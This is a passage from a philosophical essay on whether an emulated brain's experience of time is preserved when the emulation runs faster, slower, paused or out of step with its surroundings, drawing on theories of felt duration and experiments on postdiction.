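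Mirroring has weaker and stronger versions, and only the strongest poses a problem for preservation. A weak version requires only that if we hear A before B, our experience of A comes before our experience of B. The fast run satisfies this because it keeps the order of events. A stronger version also requires that if one note seems twice as long as another, the experience of it takes twice as long. The fast run satisfies this too, provided $k$ stays constant. But suppose experiences present durations in absolute terms, so that the song seems to last a definite length of time. The woman's experience lasts 240 seconds in the original run and 24 in the fast one. If matching is true, the song seems to last 240 seconds in the original run and 24 in the fast one, so the experience has not been preserved.

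Durations of 24 seconds and 240 seconds differ in any unit, so it doesn't help to say that we don't perceive durations in seconds. Peacocke holds that we see a table's width without seeing it in inches as opposed to centimetres. Presumably we also hear a note's length without hearing it in seconds as opposed to heleks, a Hebrew unit of three and a third seconds.

The woman says that the song lasted four minutes in both runs. The theorist could say that in the fast run she is wrong about how long it seemed, but then the speed-switching argument counts against the theory. A better reply is that her word "minute" has a different meaning there. She learned it from clocks like the one above the stove, and in a kitchen that has always run at $k = 10$, a minute on those clocks takes six seconds of laboratory time. Her report is then true, and the song still seems 24 seconds long. But this makes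 the difference between the runs a difference in what her experience is *about*. Two experiences could differ in that way and still feel alike, just as two people could have identical feelings of thirst on planets with chemically different water. The theorist needs a further reason to think that absolute length is part of the feeling.

Matching combined with absolute durations also has trouble with ordinary brains. Phillips imagines a climber whose one-second fall seems to last ten. Matching implies that her experience of the fall lasts ten seconds, so nine of them come after she has hit the ground and perhaps lost consciousness. Lee makes a similar point about the "oddball" effect. When one red disc appears in a series of black discs shown for 1,050 ms each, the red disc seems to last as long as the others even though it is shown for only 800 ms. If the experience of the red disc took 250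 ms longer than the disc itself, later experiences would be delayed, and after forty such discs the viewer's experience would be ten seconds behind the screen. Phillips answers that repetition may make the experiences of the black discs *shorter* than the discs, in which case no delay builds up. This is a fair reply to Lee's example, but it doesn't solve the problem of the climber.

Phillips keeps mirroring but denies that we perceive durations absolutely. The climber's experience presents the fall as lasting as long as a great deal of thinking, and the experience does last that long, because she did a great deal of thinking in one second. So her experience doesn't have to continue after she lands. The experience of the woman in the kitchen presents the song as lasting as long as 960 words of thought, and the experience takes exactly that long at any speed. Mirroring therefore makes laboratory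 time matter only if we also perceive durations absolutely.

### What one could do in the time

On Simon Prosser's account in *Experiencing Time* (2016), how long an interval feels depends on what the person could do in it. Similarly, on some theories of how we see size, a table looks large or small relative to the viewer's body, so it looks vast to Alice when she shrinks in Wonderland. In the same way, a pause would seem long to someone who could do a lot before it ended.

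Between two verses of the song, the woman has time to lift her cup, sip and put it down. In the fast run, the gap and all the movements of her emulated arm take a tenth as long by the laboratory clock. The same actions still fit into the gap, so on this account it feels the same. Here, too, nobody has said how to add up possible actions over an hour, in which a person could do countless different things, but comparing two runs with the same possible actions doesn't require a total.

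A person who lies still, or is paralysed, presumably still feels time pass. If so, the possible actions should include mental ones, such as shifting attention or deciding to hum along, which brings the account closer to Arstila's. This makes no difference in the closed kitchen, because her mental actions speed up by the same factor.

### Quickly and Slowly

All of these theories assume that a stretch of experience has a felt length, and they are attempts to explain what that length is. Lee (2013) argues in a draft paper, *Subjective Duration*, that in the most natural sense it has none. Lee later wrote the chapter *Making sense of subjective time* for the Routledge handbook of temporal experience, edited by Phillips.

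Lee imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly. A one-second flash seems to Slowly the way a two-second flash seems to Quickly, and their experiences of every other duration and rate of change that both can perceive differ correspondingly. The names describe how fast the world seems to go by, so Slowly has the faster internal clock. Neither is mistaken, because each perceives time in the way that is normal for them. An emulation at $k = 2$ that watched the real world would be in Slowly's position, and the original brain would be in Quickly's.

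One possible explanation of the difference is that Slowly's stream of experience contains more felt time per second of clock time. Lee calls this supposed quantity "phenomenal duration". It would be part of what a whole stretch of experience is like, and would measure how long the stretch felt. If it existed, the question about the song would have a definite answer, though not an obvious one. If the amount of felt time depends on how much information the brain processes, as one group of psychologists has proposed, the fast run has as much as the original. David Eagleman and Vani Pariyadath propose instead that felt duration is the energy that certain perceptual processes use. A uniformly accelerated brain uses the same energy per spike, so the total is unchanged. (The electricity a digital computer uses doesn't correspond to the emulated brain's energy use in this way, but the proposal treats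 energy as a sign of how much information the brain handles, which doesn't change.) But if a basic law tied felt time to clock time, the fast run would contain only a tenth as much.

Lee gives several reasons to think there is no such quantity. If there were a single measure for the whole stream, a distortion in one sense would spread to the others. But Pariyadath and Eagleman found that when an odd sound seemed to last longer than it did, a light flickering at the same time didn't seem to flicker more slowly. A defender could give each sense its own measure, but would then have to say how many measures there are. Felt time also can't be the amount of information in experience. Hearing tracks time more finely than sight does, but time doesn't pass more slowly in what we hear, and closing our eyes doesn't make it speed up. Lee accepts that the brain may *use* the flow of information to keep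 time, but thinks that a creature with no mechanism to register the flow would have no sense of duration.

Lee's main reason concerns the structure of experience. On the *extensional* view, which Barry Dainton has developed in most detail, hearing a melody is a process made up of smaller experiences, one for each note, spread out in time as the notes are. On the *atomic* view, which Lee holds, an experience of A followed by B presents both together *as* one after the other, much as a sentence can report a whole battle in order without taking as long as the battle did. The experience has no smaller experiences as parts. A stream of consciousness is a series of these atoms, which may overlap. Each atom can present an event as long or short, but only atoms have a feel of their own, so a five-minute stretch of many atoms has no felt length as a whole.

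Lee supports atomism by pointing out that scientific models of how the brain perceives motion or rhythm start with a signal spread out in time and end with a representation that contains the whole pattern at once. He thinks experience depends on the end result. An extensionalist could reply that this is how the brain stores information about a pattern, and that the experience might still be the process of taking it in. In *Experience and Time*, Builes and Impagnatiello defend a view close to atomism on different grounds, arguing that if our most basic experiences took up time, what we experience now would depend implausibly on the future. Neither argument has ended the debate, and Dainton and Phillips both remain extensionalists.

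On Lee's account, all that remains of felt duration is how long an experience seems to have lasted when the person looks back on it. He calls this the *retrospective view*. Looking back is itself an atom with its own feel, and after five minutes Slowly may feel that more time has passed than Quickly does. But that feeling is part of a later moment and concerns how the past seems then, so we can't learn anything intrinsic about the five minutes from it.

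Lee calls the result a paradox. We can pair each moment $t$ of a constant five-minute pain with the moment $3t$ of a constant fifteen-minute pain of the same intensity, and the two moments in every pair feel the same. If a stretch of pain has no felt qualities beyond those of its moments, nothing intrinsic to how the two pains feel distinguishes them. Lee argues that making the atoms last longer doesn't resolve the paradox, because we can still pair them off.

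In Lee's example only the pains match. During the fifteen-minute pain the sufferer has more thoughts and more time to get fed up. A speed change is a purer case because the equation $x_k(t) = x(kt)$ pairs the two runs in the same way but includes every thought and every impression of how long the song has been going on. Lee comes close to this with a film example, in which two people with different rates of experience could have matching experiences throughout if one of them watched the film at double speed. (The draft gives the fast version to Quickly, but by Lee's definitions Slowly should have it.) Any two runs of a closed emulation match in this way.

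So when the song ends and the woman looks back, she has the same impression of its length in every run, provided her brain's state fixes what she experiences at that moment. Lee suggests that such an impression may be of the relation between the clock time an event takes and the rate of the brain's timekeeping processes. If so, it is also accurate in every run, since 24 seconds at ten times the normal rate stands in the same relation as 240 seconds at the normal rate. But on Lee's view, the question of whether the listening felt equally long while it was happening has no answer, because the listening has no felt length to compare.

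Lee admits that this is hard to accept. A person's impression of a pain's length can change from one minute to the next, and a pain may be so disorienting that it leaves no impression of length at all, in which case it would seem to have no felt length. He says that we must accept such consequences, because we only infer an intrinsic difference between five minutes of pain and an hour of it, and never observe one directly through introspection.

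### When "it felt just as long" is true

Suppose the emulated woman says, after the 24-second run, that the song felt as long as it did the first time she heard it. The status of her statement depends on the theory. The table assumes that the emulation is closed, that it runs at a steady speed, and that she has experiences.

| Theory | What felt duration depends on | "It felt just as long" |
|---|---|---|
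| Von Baer | Number of moments | True |
| Phillips, Arstila | Events relative to one's own mental activity | True |
| Merino-Rajme | Impression of how many quanta one noticed | True if the quanta speed up too |
| Prosser | What one could do in the time | True |
| Matching with absolute durations | Clock time of the experience | False, if absolute length is part of the feeling |
| Bergson | A flow that doesn't speed up with the world | False |
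| Lee, looking back | Later impression of the length | True |
| Lee, during the song | Nothing, since stretches have no felt length | Empty |

Under every theory that makes her statement true, the song is measured against something else in the emulation, and changing the speed leaves that comparison unchanged. Her statement can be false only under a theory in which the song is measured against something whose pace doesn't change with the emulation's speed, such as Bergson's flow or a law that ties feeling to the laboratory clock.

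## Postdiction, pauses and when a slowed emulation has an experience

Theories of felt duration cover whole stretches of experience, such as two hearings of a song. They don't settle when, by the wall clock, the woman has a particular experience, such as hearing one note. In an ordinary brain this uncertainty is a few hundred milliseconds, which rarely matters. At $k = 0.001$ it is several minutes, during which the engineers could pause the machine or switch it off for good. Whether she would already have heard the note depends on how brains combine events that happen at slightly different times.

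### A spot that turns green too soon

A stimulus can change how a person experiences an earlier one, an effect psychologists call *postdiction*. In 1976 Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau flashed a red spot on a screen and then, 200 ms later, a green spot a short distance away. People reported a single spot that moved across the gap and abruptly turned from red to green partway. This effect, known as *colour phi*, puzzled the philosopher Nelson Goodman, whose question had prompted the experiment. The spot seems to turn green before it arrives, but the brain has no information about anything green until the second flash, so it must work out the middle of the motion afterwards.

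In a 1992 article, Dennett and Kinsbourne compared two explanations of the apparent movement. On the "Stalinesque" explanation, named after Stalin's show trials, the brain holds the red spot back from consciousness until the green one arrives, adds the movement, and releases the finished sequence. On the "Orwellian" explanation, the person briefly sees two stationary spots, and a false memory of movement then replaces that experience. Suppose someone has to press a button on seeing red, and presses it too early for the green spot to have played a part. On the Orwellian explanation, she was already conscious of a stationary red spot, whereas on the Stalinesque one, she pressed the button before she was conscious of either spot.

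Both explanations fit everything a person could say and everything a scientist could measure. Both put the false movement at the same place in the brain and differ only on whether that place comes before or after consciousness. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the difference is merely verbal, because the brain has no fixed point at which contents become conscious. On their Multiple Drafts model, different parts of the brain settle on different contents at different times and keep revising them. A question or a task, which Dennett and Kinsbourne call a *probe*, elicits one version of events, and no version is the true record of what the person experienced.

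They also distinguish the time a representation is about from the time it occurs. British soldiers died at the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, fifteen days after diplomats in Belgium had signed a truce. A commander in Calcutta might have heard about the battle first, but he could have worked out the right order from the dates on the letters. Similarly, a brain can represent the movement as coming before the green spot even though it computed the movement afterwards.

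### Offsets that cancel

Colour phi reaches back about 200 ms. Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, measured an effect that reaches back more than twice as far. Their display starts with a vertical line in the centre of the screen. Pairs of lines then appear on either side of it, each pair further out than the last. Every line is visible for 20 ms. The later lines mask the central one, so observers don't see it. They see two streams of lines moving apart, and they watch one stream.

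Some of the lines have an *offset*, meaning that the lower half sits slightly to the left or right of the upper half. If only the central line has one, observers see the offset in the moving stream, even though every line in the stream is straight. The experimenters adjusted the size of the offsets until each observer judged the direction of a single offset correctly about 75% of the time. They then gave a later line an offset in the opposite direction and counted how often the answers matched the direction of the central offset. A score near 75% would mean that the central offset dominated, near 25% that the later one did, and near 50% that the two cancelled out.

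For ten observers, the offsets cancelled when the later one came 290 or 450 ms after the central line. At 570 ms they no longer cancelled, and observers reported the later offset. The experimenters then explained the display and asked for the central offset alone. No observer could pick it out when the later offset came at 290 ms, and about half still couldn't at 450 ms.

A further experiment used offsets at 0, 330 and 490 ms, with the middle one opposite to the others. When only the first two were shown, they cancelled, with a score of 52.2%. When only the first and third were shown, observers could report the later one, with a score of 27.4%. With all three present, the first two still cancelled, and observers could report the third separately. Closeness in time can't explain this, since the second and third offsets were only 160 ms apart, while the two that cancelled were 330 ms apart.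 Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues infer that offsets combine only if they fall in the same window, and that a new window opens when the old one closes. They also found that the window opens when the display starts, whether or not the central line has an offset.

Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski had already proposed a general account of this kind in *Time Slices* (2016). On their account, the brain unconsciously analyses features such as colour and duration, continuously and in fine detail, and the person becomes conscious of the results all at once. Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig argued in 2020 that long-lasting postdiction supports this account. If they are right, people become conscious of new things only two or three times a second.

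The psychologist Peter White, in a 2022 letter to Inference, accepts the cancelling but not the conclusion. He notes that 450 ms was the longest window for any individual and the average was about 370 ms. More importantly, other processes combine information over different periods. People can read a word whose letters appear at different times if they all appear within 80 ms. They can put together the corners of a square over 240 ms, and letters made of dots over up to 500 ms. The longest known period is about 3,000 ms, and White doubts that anyone would propose conscious frames three seconds long. He thinks that each process delivers its result when it finishes, so the contents of experience arrive piecemeal.

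White's objection to the general claim seems right. The experiments give good evidence of windows in one kind of display, from groups of eight to ten people. (The three-offset experiment had eleven, but the experimenters excluded two whose results didn't fit the expected window.) They don't show that everything a person sees waits for the same window to close. *Building perception block by block* (Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog, 2019) replies to other critics that simple *sliding* windows can't account for the data. That reply doesn't answer White, because each of his processes can have a window with sharp edges.

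### Three minutes into the display

Suppose the emulated woman watches this display on her kitchen screen at $k = 0.001$, and her window is one of the long ones.

| Event | Emulated time | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|
| Central line appears, offset to the left | 0 ms | 0 |
| Fourth pair of lines appears | 170 ms | 2 min 50 s |
| Line with an offset to the right appears | 330 ms | 5 min 30 s |
| Window closes | 450 ms | 7 min 30 s |
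| Line with another offset to the left appears | 490 ms | 8 min 10 s |
| Display ends | 750 ms | 12 min 30 s |

At minute three, the fourth pair of lines is on the emulated screen, and the emulated visual system has registered an offset to the left. The offset that will cancel it won't appear for another two and a half minutes. What does she experience at that point, and what will she have experienced if the engineers stop the run there permanently?

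If Herzog and colleagues are right, she hasn't yet seen any part of the display. An attraction of their view is that this answer doesn't depend on what the engineers do next. The processing so far is unconscious, and she will become conscious of the result at seven and a half minutes, when the two offsets have already cancelled. If the engineers stop the run at minute three, she never sees the display. The view leaves open what she is conscious of in the meantime. Herzog and Doerig write in their letter to Inference that consciousness occurs only at certain moments. If each percept lasts until the next one, she spends the seven and a half minutes seeing the blank screen from before the display. If it lasts only as long as the brain takes to produce it, she spends most of that time seeing nothing. But the same gap exists at $k = 1$, where it lasts less than half a second.

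Dennett and Kinsbourne would say that the question about minute three has no answer. Parts of the emulated brain have settled on "line" and "offset to the left", and those contents could still affect what she says or does, but nothing makes that state conscious or unconscious. They think that the distinction between "not yet observed" and "already observed" applies over long stretches of time but not over short ones. What counts as short depends on how quickly the brain works. They estimate that the distinction can fail for up to several hundred milliseconds in a human brain, so in this emulation there could be several minutes of laboratory time during which there was no fact about whether the woman had seen a line.

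An emulation is ideal for testing Dennett and Kinsbourne's claim. In a living brain, a probe at 180 ms disturbs whatever would have happened at 200 ms, but the engineers can restore the emulation to its saved state and rerun it with a probe at 180 ms, then at 181 ms, and so on. They would then have a complete list of what she does and says in response to a probe at every moment. Dennett and Kinsbourne would say that there is nothing further to find out. Anyone who thinks she *really* sees the line at one of those moments would have to say what else, besides this list and the complete record of her neurons, could settle the matter.

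Someone who ties experience to the ongoing process would say she is already seeing something at minute three. Rufin VanRullen suggests a version of this view in a review for Inference (2022). He thinks that simple experience refreshes about ten times a second, and that the brain needs up to 500 ms more to fix a percept in memory so that the person can report it. Until then, later events can overwrite it. If so, she has had at least one brief glimpse of the display by minute three, and it may have included an offset to the left. She keeps no memory of that glimpse if the run continues, but if the run stops there, it is the last thing she sees.

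Evidence for glimpses that nobody can report is necessarily thin. VanRullen relies partly on an experiment in which people pointed to the more attractive of two photographed faces, and a sleight-of-hand artist gave them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Their pointing shows that they had seen the first photograph, but in the line display there is no similar sign that anyone was ever conscious of the central offset alone. Herzog and Doerig ask why such a glimpse should count as conscious rather than as another stage of unconscious processing. In *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*, Michel and Doerig use long-lasting postdiction to argue against theories on which adequate processing in the brain's sensory areas is enough to make a person conscious of a feature.

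On White's piecemeal view, the answer depends on the feature. Since 180 ms is long enough for some processes to finish, the woman might already see that something is moving outwards but not yet see any offset.

Those who think an experience is spread out over the process that produces it might take the stranger view that what she experiences at minute three depends on what comes later, because it is part of a longer experience that isn't finished. The engineers could then decide at minute four what she had experienced a minute earlier, by stopping the run or letting it continue. Nobody has a minute to do this with an ordinary brain, but the theory already implies that the past depends on the future over 330 ms, and slowing the emulation only makes this more obvious.

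### What each side can take from postdiction

A defender of the preservation view can use colour phi against mirroring, the idea that an experience must itself have the order and duration it presents. The brain seems to represent order much as a dated letter represents a date, which stays the same however long the letter takes to arrive. White similarly argues that the percept of a flash as lasting 50 ms need not itself last 50 ms, just as the percept of a 30 cm line isn't 30 cm long. A slowed brain that represents the flash as lasting 50 ms of emulated time can therefore represent it just as the original did.

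This removes one reason to expect a slowed emulation to have stretched experiences, but it doesn't show that the emulation has experiences at all. Someone can agree that the content of a moment of experience is independent of its timing and still hold that the moment needs a physical event of a certain duration. The evidence also concerns ordinary brains, which represent an event within half a second of the time they represent it as happening. A thousandfold slowdown is far outside that range.

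Dennett and Kinsbourne hold that timing matters in two ways. The order in which signals arrive can determine what is represented, since a film of a spot moving left may differ from one of a spot moving right only in the order of the frames. A representation must also occur soon enough to be useful. A report of a missile launch may stay accurate forever, but it becomes useless once the missile has landed. A uniform speed change in a closed emulation satisfies both requirements, because it preserves the order of the signals and changes the speed of the simulated missile by the same factor as the brain's.

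Defenders of real timing can point instead to how long the effects last. If what a person sees depends on a process that takes 450 ms, then no instant is enough for seeing, and experience seems to need time. But this doesn't show that experience needs a certain amount of real time, because the slowed brain has extended processes too. The same process takes seven and a half minutes there, and as much happens during it as in the original brain.

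The data also suggest that the window closes when certain processing is finished, not after a fixed time. It lasts 290 ms in some people and 450 ms in others, and Herzog and Doerig report that a percept's duration increases with processing load. A basic law requiring 450 ms would have to allow for this variation. A looser law, requiring at least 100 ms or at most a second, could allow for it, but the experiments give no reason to believe in one, because every brain tested ran at about $k = 1$.

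The computer model that Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues built to fit their results stores evidence about each line and reads out the total after 425 ms. If engineers slowed the display and the rest of the model a thousandfold but left the readout at 425 ms, the readout would happen while the central line was still on the screen. The output would be an offset to the left, with nothing to cancel it. A window fixed in milliseconds would therefore change what the woman said, which a uniform speed change can't do. The timing theorist needs a limit that affects her experience without changing any of her reports, and no experiment on what people report could reveal such a limit.

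### A year between two lines

Suppose the engineers save the emulation's state at minute three, switch off the machine, and restart it a year later. When the second offset appears, it cancels the first, and the woman sees straight lines even though the two offsets occurred a year apart.

Zuboff's story *The Story of a Brain* describes a rich young man whose body is rotting. His scientist friends keep his brain in a bath and use a machine to produce in it any pattern of firing he might enjoy. When the brain's hemispheres come apart, one friend complains that the hemispheres would take two months to heal, although the young man "won't know about the waiting". The remark also applies to the woman in the kitchen.

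Nearly everyone who accepts that a digital emulation can have experiences has to accept that an experience can continue across some pauses, because the hardware often sits idle between steps. A year-long pause differs from these only in length. Someone who thinks that the year-long pause interrupts the experience, but the pauses between steps do not, has to say how long a pause is too long. A more consistent position, which some defenders of real timing hold, is that no digital emulation can have experiences because experience needs continuous physical activity.

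It doesn't follow that the woman experiences anything *during* the year. The saved state is a list of numbers on a disk. If a single state were enough for experience, she would spend a year seeing one arrangement of lines, and a backup disk in a cupboard would be conscious for as long as it lasted. An argument about speed seems too weak to support that conclusion. There is also reason to doubt it, because what a state represents seems to depend on what causes it and what it causes. The number 10 in the memory stands for a neuron's voltage only because the program uses it that way, and with a different program it could stand for the price of a cup of coffee.

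On this view, experience is present at $k = 0.001$, at $k = 0.000001$ and at every other speed above zero, but absent at exactly zero. A critic could object to this jump, but such jumps are common. A train moving at any steady speed above zero eventually reaches the next station, while a stationary train never does. For the defender of preservation, zero is special because no state leads to another at that speed. A threshold of 25 ms would need some other justification.

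A run can also slow down without ever stopping. Suppose the engineers set the speed factor to fall exponentially, so that after $t$ seconds by the wall clock it is

$$k(t) = e^{-t/60}$$

The emulated time that has passed is then

$$\int_0^t e^{-s/60}\,ds = 60\left(1 - e^{-t/60}\right)$$

which gets closer and closer to 60 seconds but never reaches it. The song lasts four minutes, and the woman never gets beyond the first, even if the machine runs forever. If the speed factor falls as $1/(1 + t/60)$ instead, it also drops towards zero, but emulated time has no upper limit, and she hears the whole song in about 54 minutes. So it isn't the slowness as such that costs her the rest of the song. What matters is how much emulated time the run adds up to.

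In the exponential run, a window that opens 59.8 seconds into the song never closes. If conscious percepts appear only when windows close, she never has the percept, although the process that would produce it never stops. If experience belongs to the ongoing process, she remains in the middle of the experience forever, while the process keeps slowing. A digital machine would avoid this puzzle because its run would in effect end. With steps of 0.1 ms, it would complete 599,999 of them in a little over 13 minutes and never finish another.

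### Moments computed out of order

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a software copy of a man named Paul Durham counts aloud while an experimenter computes the successive moments of his life in scrambled order. The counting seems normal to him. Durham concludes that no machine has to put his moments in sequence, and that the right pattern could assemble itself from events scattered like dust through space and time. Egan has since written that the orderliness of our world counts against this "dust theory".

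Zuboff reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a brain cut into pieces. The friends first think of joining the separated hemispheres with tiny wires that carry impulses across the gap. They then realize that a device could deliver the same impulses to each half on schedule, without connecting them. Eventually every neuron has its own bath and its own device, and the neurons all fire as they would have in the intact brain. A sceptic finally points out that, by this reasoning, the friends needn't do anything, since the neurons in other people's heads already fire in every pattern required.

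The preservation view may look like the start of this slide:

1. Experience stays the same however long each state of the emulated brain lasts.
2. It therefore survives pauses of any length between states.
3. So it doesn't matter when a machine computes each state, or in what order.
4. So the states need not cause one another, and it is enough that they occur.
5. States of the right kind occur somewhere in any large world, so everyone's experiences happen whether or not anybody runs anything.

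The place to stop is step 4, because of what a scrambled run would involve. Each state of a brain model follows from the one before, so a computer generally can't work out the state at the third minute without first working out the earlier ones. To scramble the song, the engineers would first run the emulation in order and save its state every tenth of a second. They could then restart it from each of the 2,400 saved states, in any order or all at once, and run each for a tenth of a second.

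Each of these short runs has the right causal past, because its starting state came from the original run, as it does when an emulation restarts after a year on a disk. A defender of preservation can therefore grant step 3 for this case, since the order in which the machine does the work isn't the order in which the states depend on one another. But each short run lacks a future, because the next run starts from the saved copy and not from where this one ended. The engineers stop each run for good after 100 ms of emulated time, which brings back the question about minute three. If percepts appear only when a window closes, and a window lasts 450 ms, fewer than a quarter of the short runs contain a percept, whereas all of them contain a fragment of the song if experience belongs to the ongoing process.

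Unlike the earlier steps, step 4 removes the dependence of each state on the previous one and keeps only a collection of states that happen to match. It assumes that experience depends only on *which* states occur. The preservation view doesn't need that premise. At every speed the same rule $F$ produces each state from the previous one, so slowing and pausing preserve the causal relations that the principle of organizational invariance concerns. The preservation view can therefore block step 4 by rejecting the premise, without changing its account of slow or paused runs.

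Requiring causal links between neurons does create a problem elsewhere. *Minds and Material Composition* describes a "de-integrated brain", in which a central controller makes every neuron fire at the right moment and no neuron affects any other. If engineers put the woman's neurons under such a controller one at a time, she would go on saying that she liked the song. Anyone who thinks causal links matter has to say that her experience fades or stops along the way, though nothing she says reveals it. That sounds like the result Chalmers found so implausible in the case of Joe, whose colour experiences fade.

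Joe's case differs from the woman's because his chips respond to their neighbours as his neurons did. He can still attend to the game, and if the players left the court he would say so. Once the controller has taken over, the woman's "judgment" that she hears a song no longer comes from her listening. If someone turned off the radio, she would go on praising the music until the controller's script ran out. Nothing in her attends any more, so she isn't an attentive person who fails to notice a change. But this reply works best at the end of the series. When the controller runs only a third of her neurons, she can still attend to some things, and a defender of causal links has to say what she is wrong about.

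## An emulated brain out of step with its surroundings

Until now the emulated kitchen has sped up or slowed down along with the woman in it. Suppose the engineers replace it with a real kitchen, connected to her brain through cameras, microphones and a robot body, so that the emulation is now open. She runs at $k = 10$ or $k = 0.1$, while the radio, the kettle and her visitors go on at their usual pace. On every view, her experience now depends on her speed, because changing it changes the signals that reach her brain.

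### What the kitchen is like at ten times the speed, and at a tenth

Let $u(t)$ be a signal from the real kitchen, such as the sound at a microphone. After $s$ seconds of emulated time, the laboratory clock has advanced $s/k$ seconds, so she receives $u(s/k)$. An event that takes $T$ seconds in the kitchen lasts $kT$ seconds for her, and a sound of frequency $f$ reaches her at frequency $f/k$. For her, speeds are divided by $k$ and accelerations by $k^2$.

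| In the real kitchen | At $k = 10$ | At $k = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| A song lasts 4 minutes | 40 minutes | 24 seconds |
| A voice has a pitch of 200 Hz | 20 Hz | 2,000 Hz |
| A friend speaks 4 words per second | One word every 2.5 seconds | 40 words per second |
| The friend walks at 1.4 m/s | 0.14 m/s | 14 m/s |
| A cup takes 0.43 s to fall from a table | 4.3 s | 0.043 s |
| A film shows 24 frames per second | 2.4 per second | 240 per second |
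| The robot arm moves 100 ms after a command | 1 s | 10 ms |
| Kitchen time that fits into 450 ms of emulated time | 45 ms | 4.5 s |

At $k = 10$ she would have trouble recognizing speech. A pitch of 20 Hz is about the lowest that people can hear, and the hiss of an "s", which lies mostly above 5,000 Hz, would become a much lower noise. But she could hear bats, if the microphones picked up their calls. At $k = 0.1$ her friend's voice would be a rapid squeal. Every sound above 2,000 Hz in the kitchen, including many of the sounds that distinguish one consonant from another, would reach her above 20,000 Hz, which is too high for human ears.

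Falling objects look stranger than moving people because gravity is an acceleration, so its apparent strength scales as $1/k^2$, while apparent speeds scale as $1/k$. At $k = 10$ the cup seems to fall under a hundredth of normal gravity, about a sixteenth of the Moon's. At $k = 0.1$ gravity seems a hundred times too strong, and the cup hits the floor before she can see that it has slipped.

An experiment on people in free fall provides an estimate of her sensitivity to flicker. For *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) built a wrist-worn display that alternates a digit with its negative image. When the alternation is fast enough, the two images merge and the digit disappears. In daylight, the average threshold was about 47 ms per cycle. A typical participant emulated at $k = 10$ could follow cycles as short as 4.7 ms, so she could read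 the display even at its fastest setting, 166 cycles per second. At $k = 0.1$ she could not read it above about two cycles per second.

The emulation's speed also determines which outside events her brain can combine. If the engineers ran her at $k = 10$ and showed her the display of cancelling offsets on a real screen, an offset that came 330 ms after the first would arrive 3.3 emulated seconds later, far outside her 450 ms window, and the two would no longer cancel. At $k = 0.1$, the whole 750 ms display would last 75 ms for her, and all its offsets would fall into one window.

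The same arithmetic applies to the other senses, though each has its own window. Thunder from a storm a kilometre away arrives about 2.9 seconds after the lightning. That gap is 0.29 seconds for the woman at $k = 0.1$, who might take the two for a single event, and 29 seconds for the woman at $k = 10$. Even a friend talking from ten metres away would seem out of sync with their lips to the woman at $k = 10$, because the sound reaches the microphones 29 ms after the light reaches the cameras, which is 290 ms to her.

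### A different film

The equation for the closed case shows why no view predicts that her experience stays the same. In emulated time, her brain now obeys

$$\frac{dy}{ds} = F\big(y, u(s/k)\big)$$

At $k = 1$ the input would have been $u(s)$. The rule $F$ is unchanged, but a different input soon takes the brain through different states, so even the preservation view doesn't imply that she has the same experience.

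The preservation view still predicts that the open emulation at $k = 10$ has the same experience as an ordinary brain at $k = 1$ in a world where everything happened ten times more slowly. That brain would also receive $u(s/10)$ and pass through the same states. A timing-dependent theorist would say that their experiences might still differ, since one brain runs ten times faster than the other by the clock beside it. Both views predict that the kitchen will seem strange, so its strangeness isn't evidence for either over the other.

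Slow-motion and time-lapse films give some idea of what her experience would be like. Lee points out that they reveal patterns we otherwise can't perceive, such as the beating of a hummingbird's wings or a plant wrapping its tendrils around a support. *Slow motion in films and video clips* (2018) adds that speeding up human movement on film often makes it comical. But films change the timing only of what the audience sees and hears, while the woman's touch and body are also out of step with her surroundings.

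Brains may partly adjust to such a world. Eagleman, Tse and colleagues (2005), in *Time and the Brain*, describe an experiment in which people judged the length of a flash that appeared during a film. The flash seemed shorter when the film was in slow motion than when it ran at normal speed, but only if viewers could predict the movements on the screen from ordinary physics. Eagleman and his colleagues suggest that the brain compares what it sees with what it expects to see, and slows or speeds its sense of time to fit. If so, the kitchen might come to look a little less slow to the woman at $k = 10$. Nobody has tested whether the adjustment could make up for a factor of ten, which seems unlikely.

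Her own actions cause a separate difficulty. At $k = 10$, she decides to lift the cup, and a second passes before she feels her arm move. The same review describes people who pressed a key and saw a flash after a fixed delay. Once they had got used to the delay, a flash that came sooner than usual seemed to come before the key press. Suppose the woman could get used to a one-second delay in the same way. When the engineers returned her to $k = 1$, the delay would fall to 100 ms, and her arm might seem to move before she had decided to move it.

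### Bringing the two back into step

At $k = 10$, playing a recording of the song ten times faster puts the woman back in step. A live conversation can't be sped up this way, because she would need to hear words that her friend hasn't said yet. The engineers could instead use a device that stores each word and replays it at her pace. A word that her friend takes 250 ms to say would take 25 ms to play, and she would hear it at its proper pitch and speed. She would then wait more than two seconds of emulated time for the next word, which would make whole sentences very hard to listen to.

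A slow emulation needs a different remedy, since it needs only signals that have already arrived. At $k = 0.1$ the engineers can store the radio programme and let her listen at her own pace. After $t$ seconds by the laboratory clock she has heard $kt$ seconds of it, so the backlog is $(1-k)t$ seconds. After one hour she has heard six minutes, and 54 minutes are waiting. This fully restores her experience of the song but ruins a conversation, since her friend would have to wait ten times as long as usual for each reply.

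Engineers could also change the size of the robot body. A leg or pendulum 100 times shorter swings ten times faster. If the woman at $k = 10$ had a body 100 times smaller, about 17 mm tall, her limbs would seem to her to swing at a normal pace. A cup shrunk by the same factor would also seem to take a normal time to fall from a table of matching size. Her full-sized friend would still seem ten times too slow, and would also look 100 times larger.

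Emulating the surroundings at her speed fully restores the closed case, provided that any people she meets there also run at that speed. Two emulations at $k = 10$ can talk to each other normally. If one runs at $k = 10$ and the other at $k = 5$, the faster one hears the slower speak at half speed, and the slower one hears the faster at double speed. What each experiences of the other depends only on the ratio of their speeds, regardless of the laboratory clock.

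### Minds that have to keep up

Some philosophers think that a mind's relation to the pace of its surroundings is part of what makes it a mind, and Dennett makes this claim about intelligence in "Fast Thinking". He writes that an intelligence slowed to suit a slower universe would be "worse than moronic" if brought back to ours. As a possible real example, he mentions the suggestion some people have made that certain patients with Parkinson's disease who seem demented have normal but terribly slowed brains. He remarks that the condition would be just as crippling if it were "merely" a change of pace.

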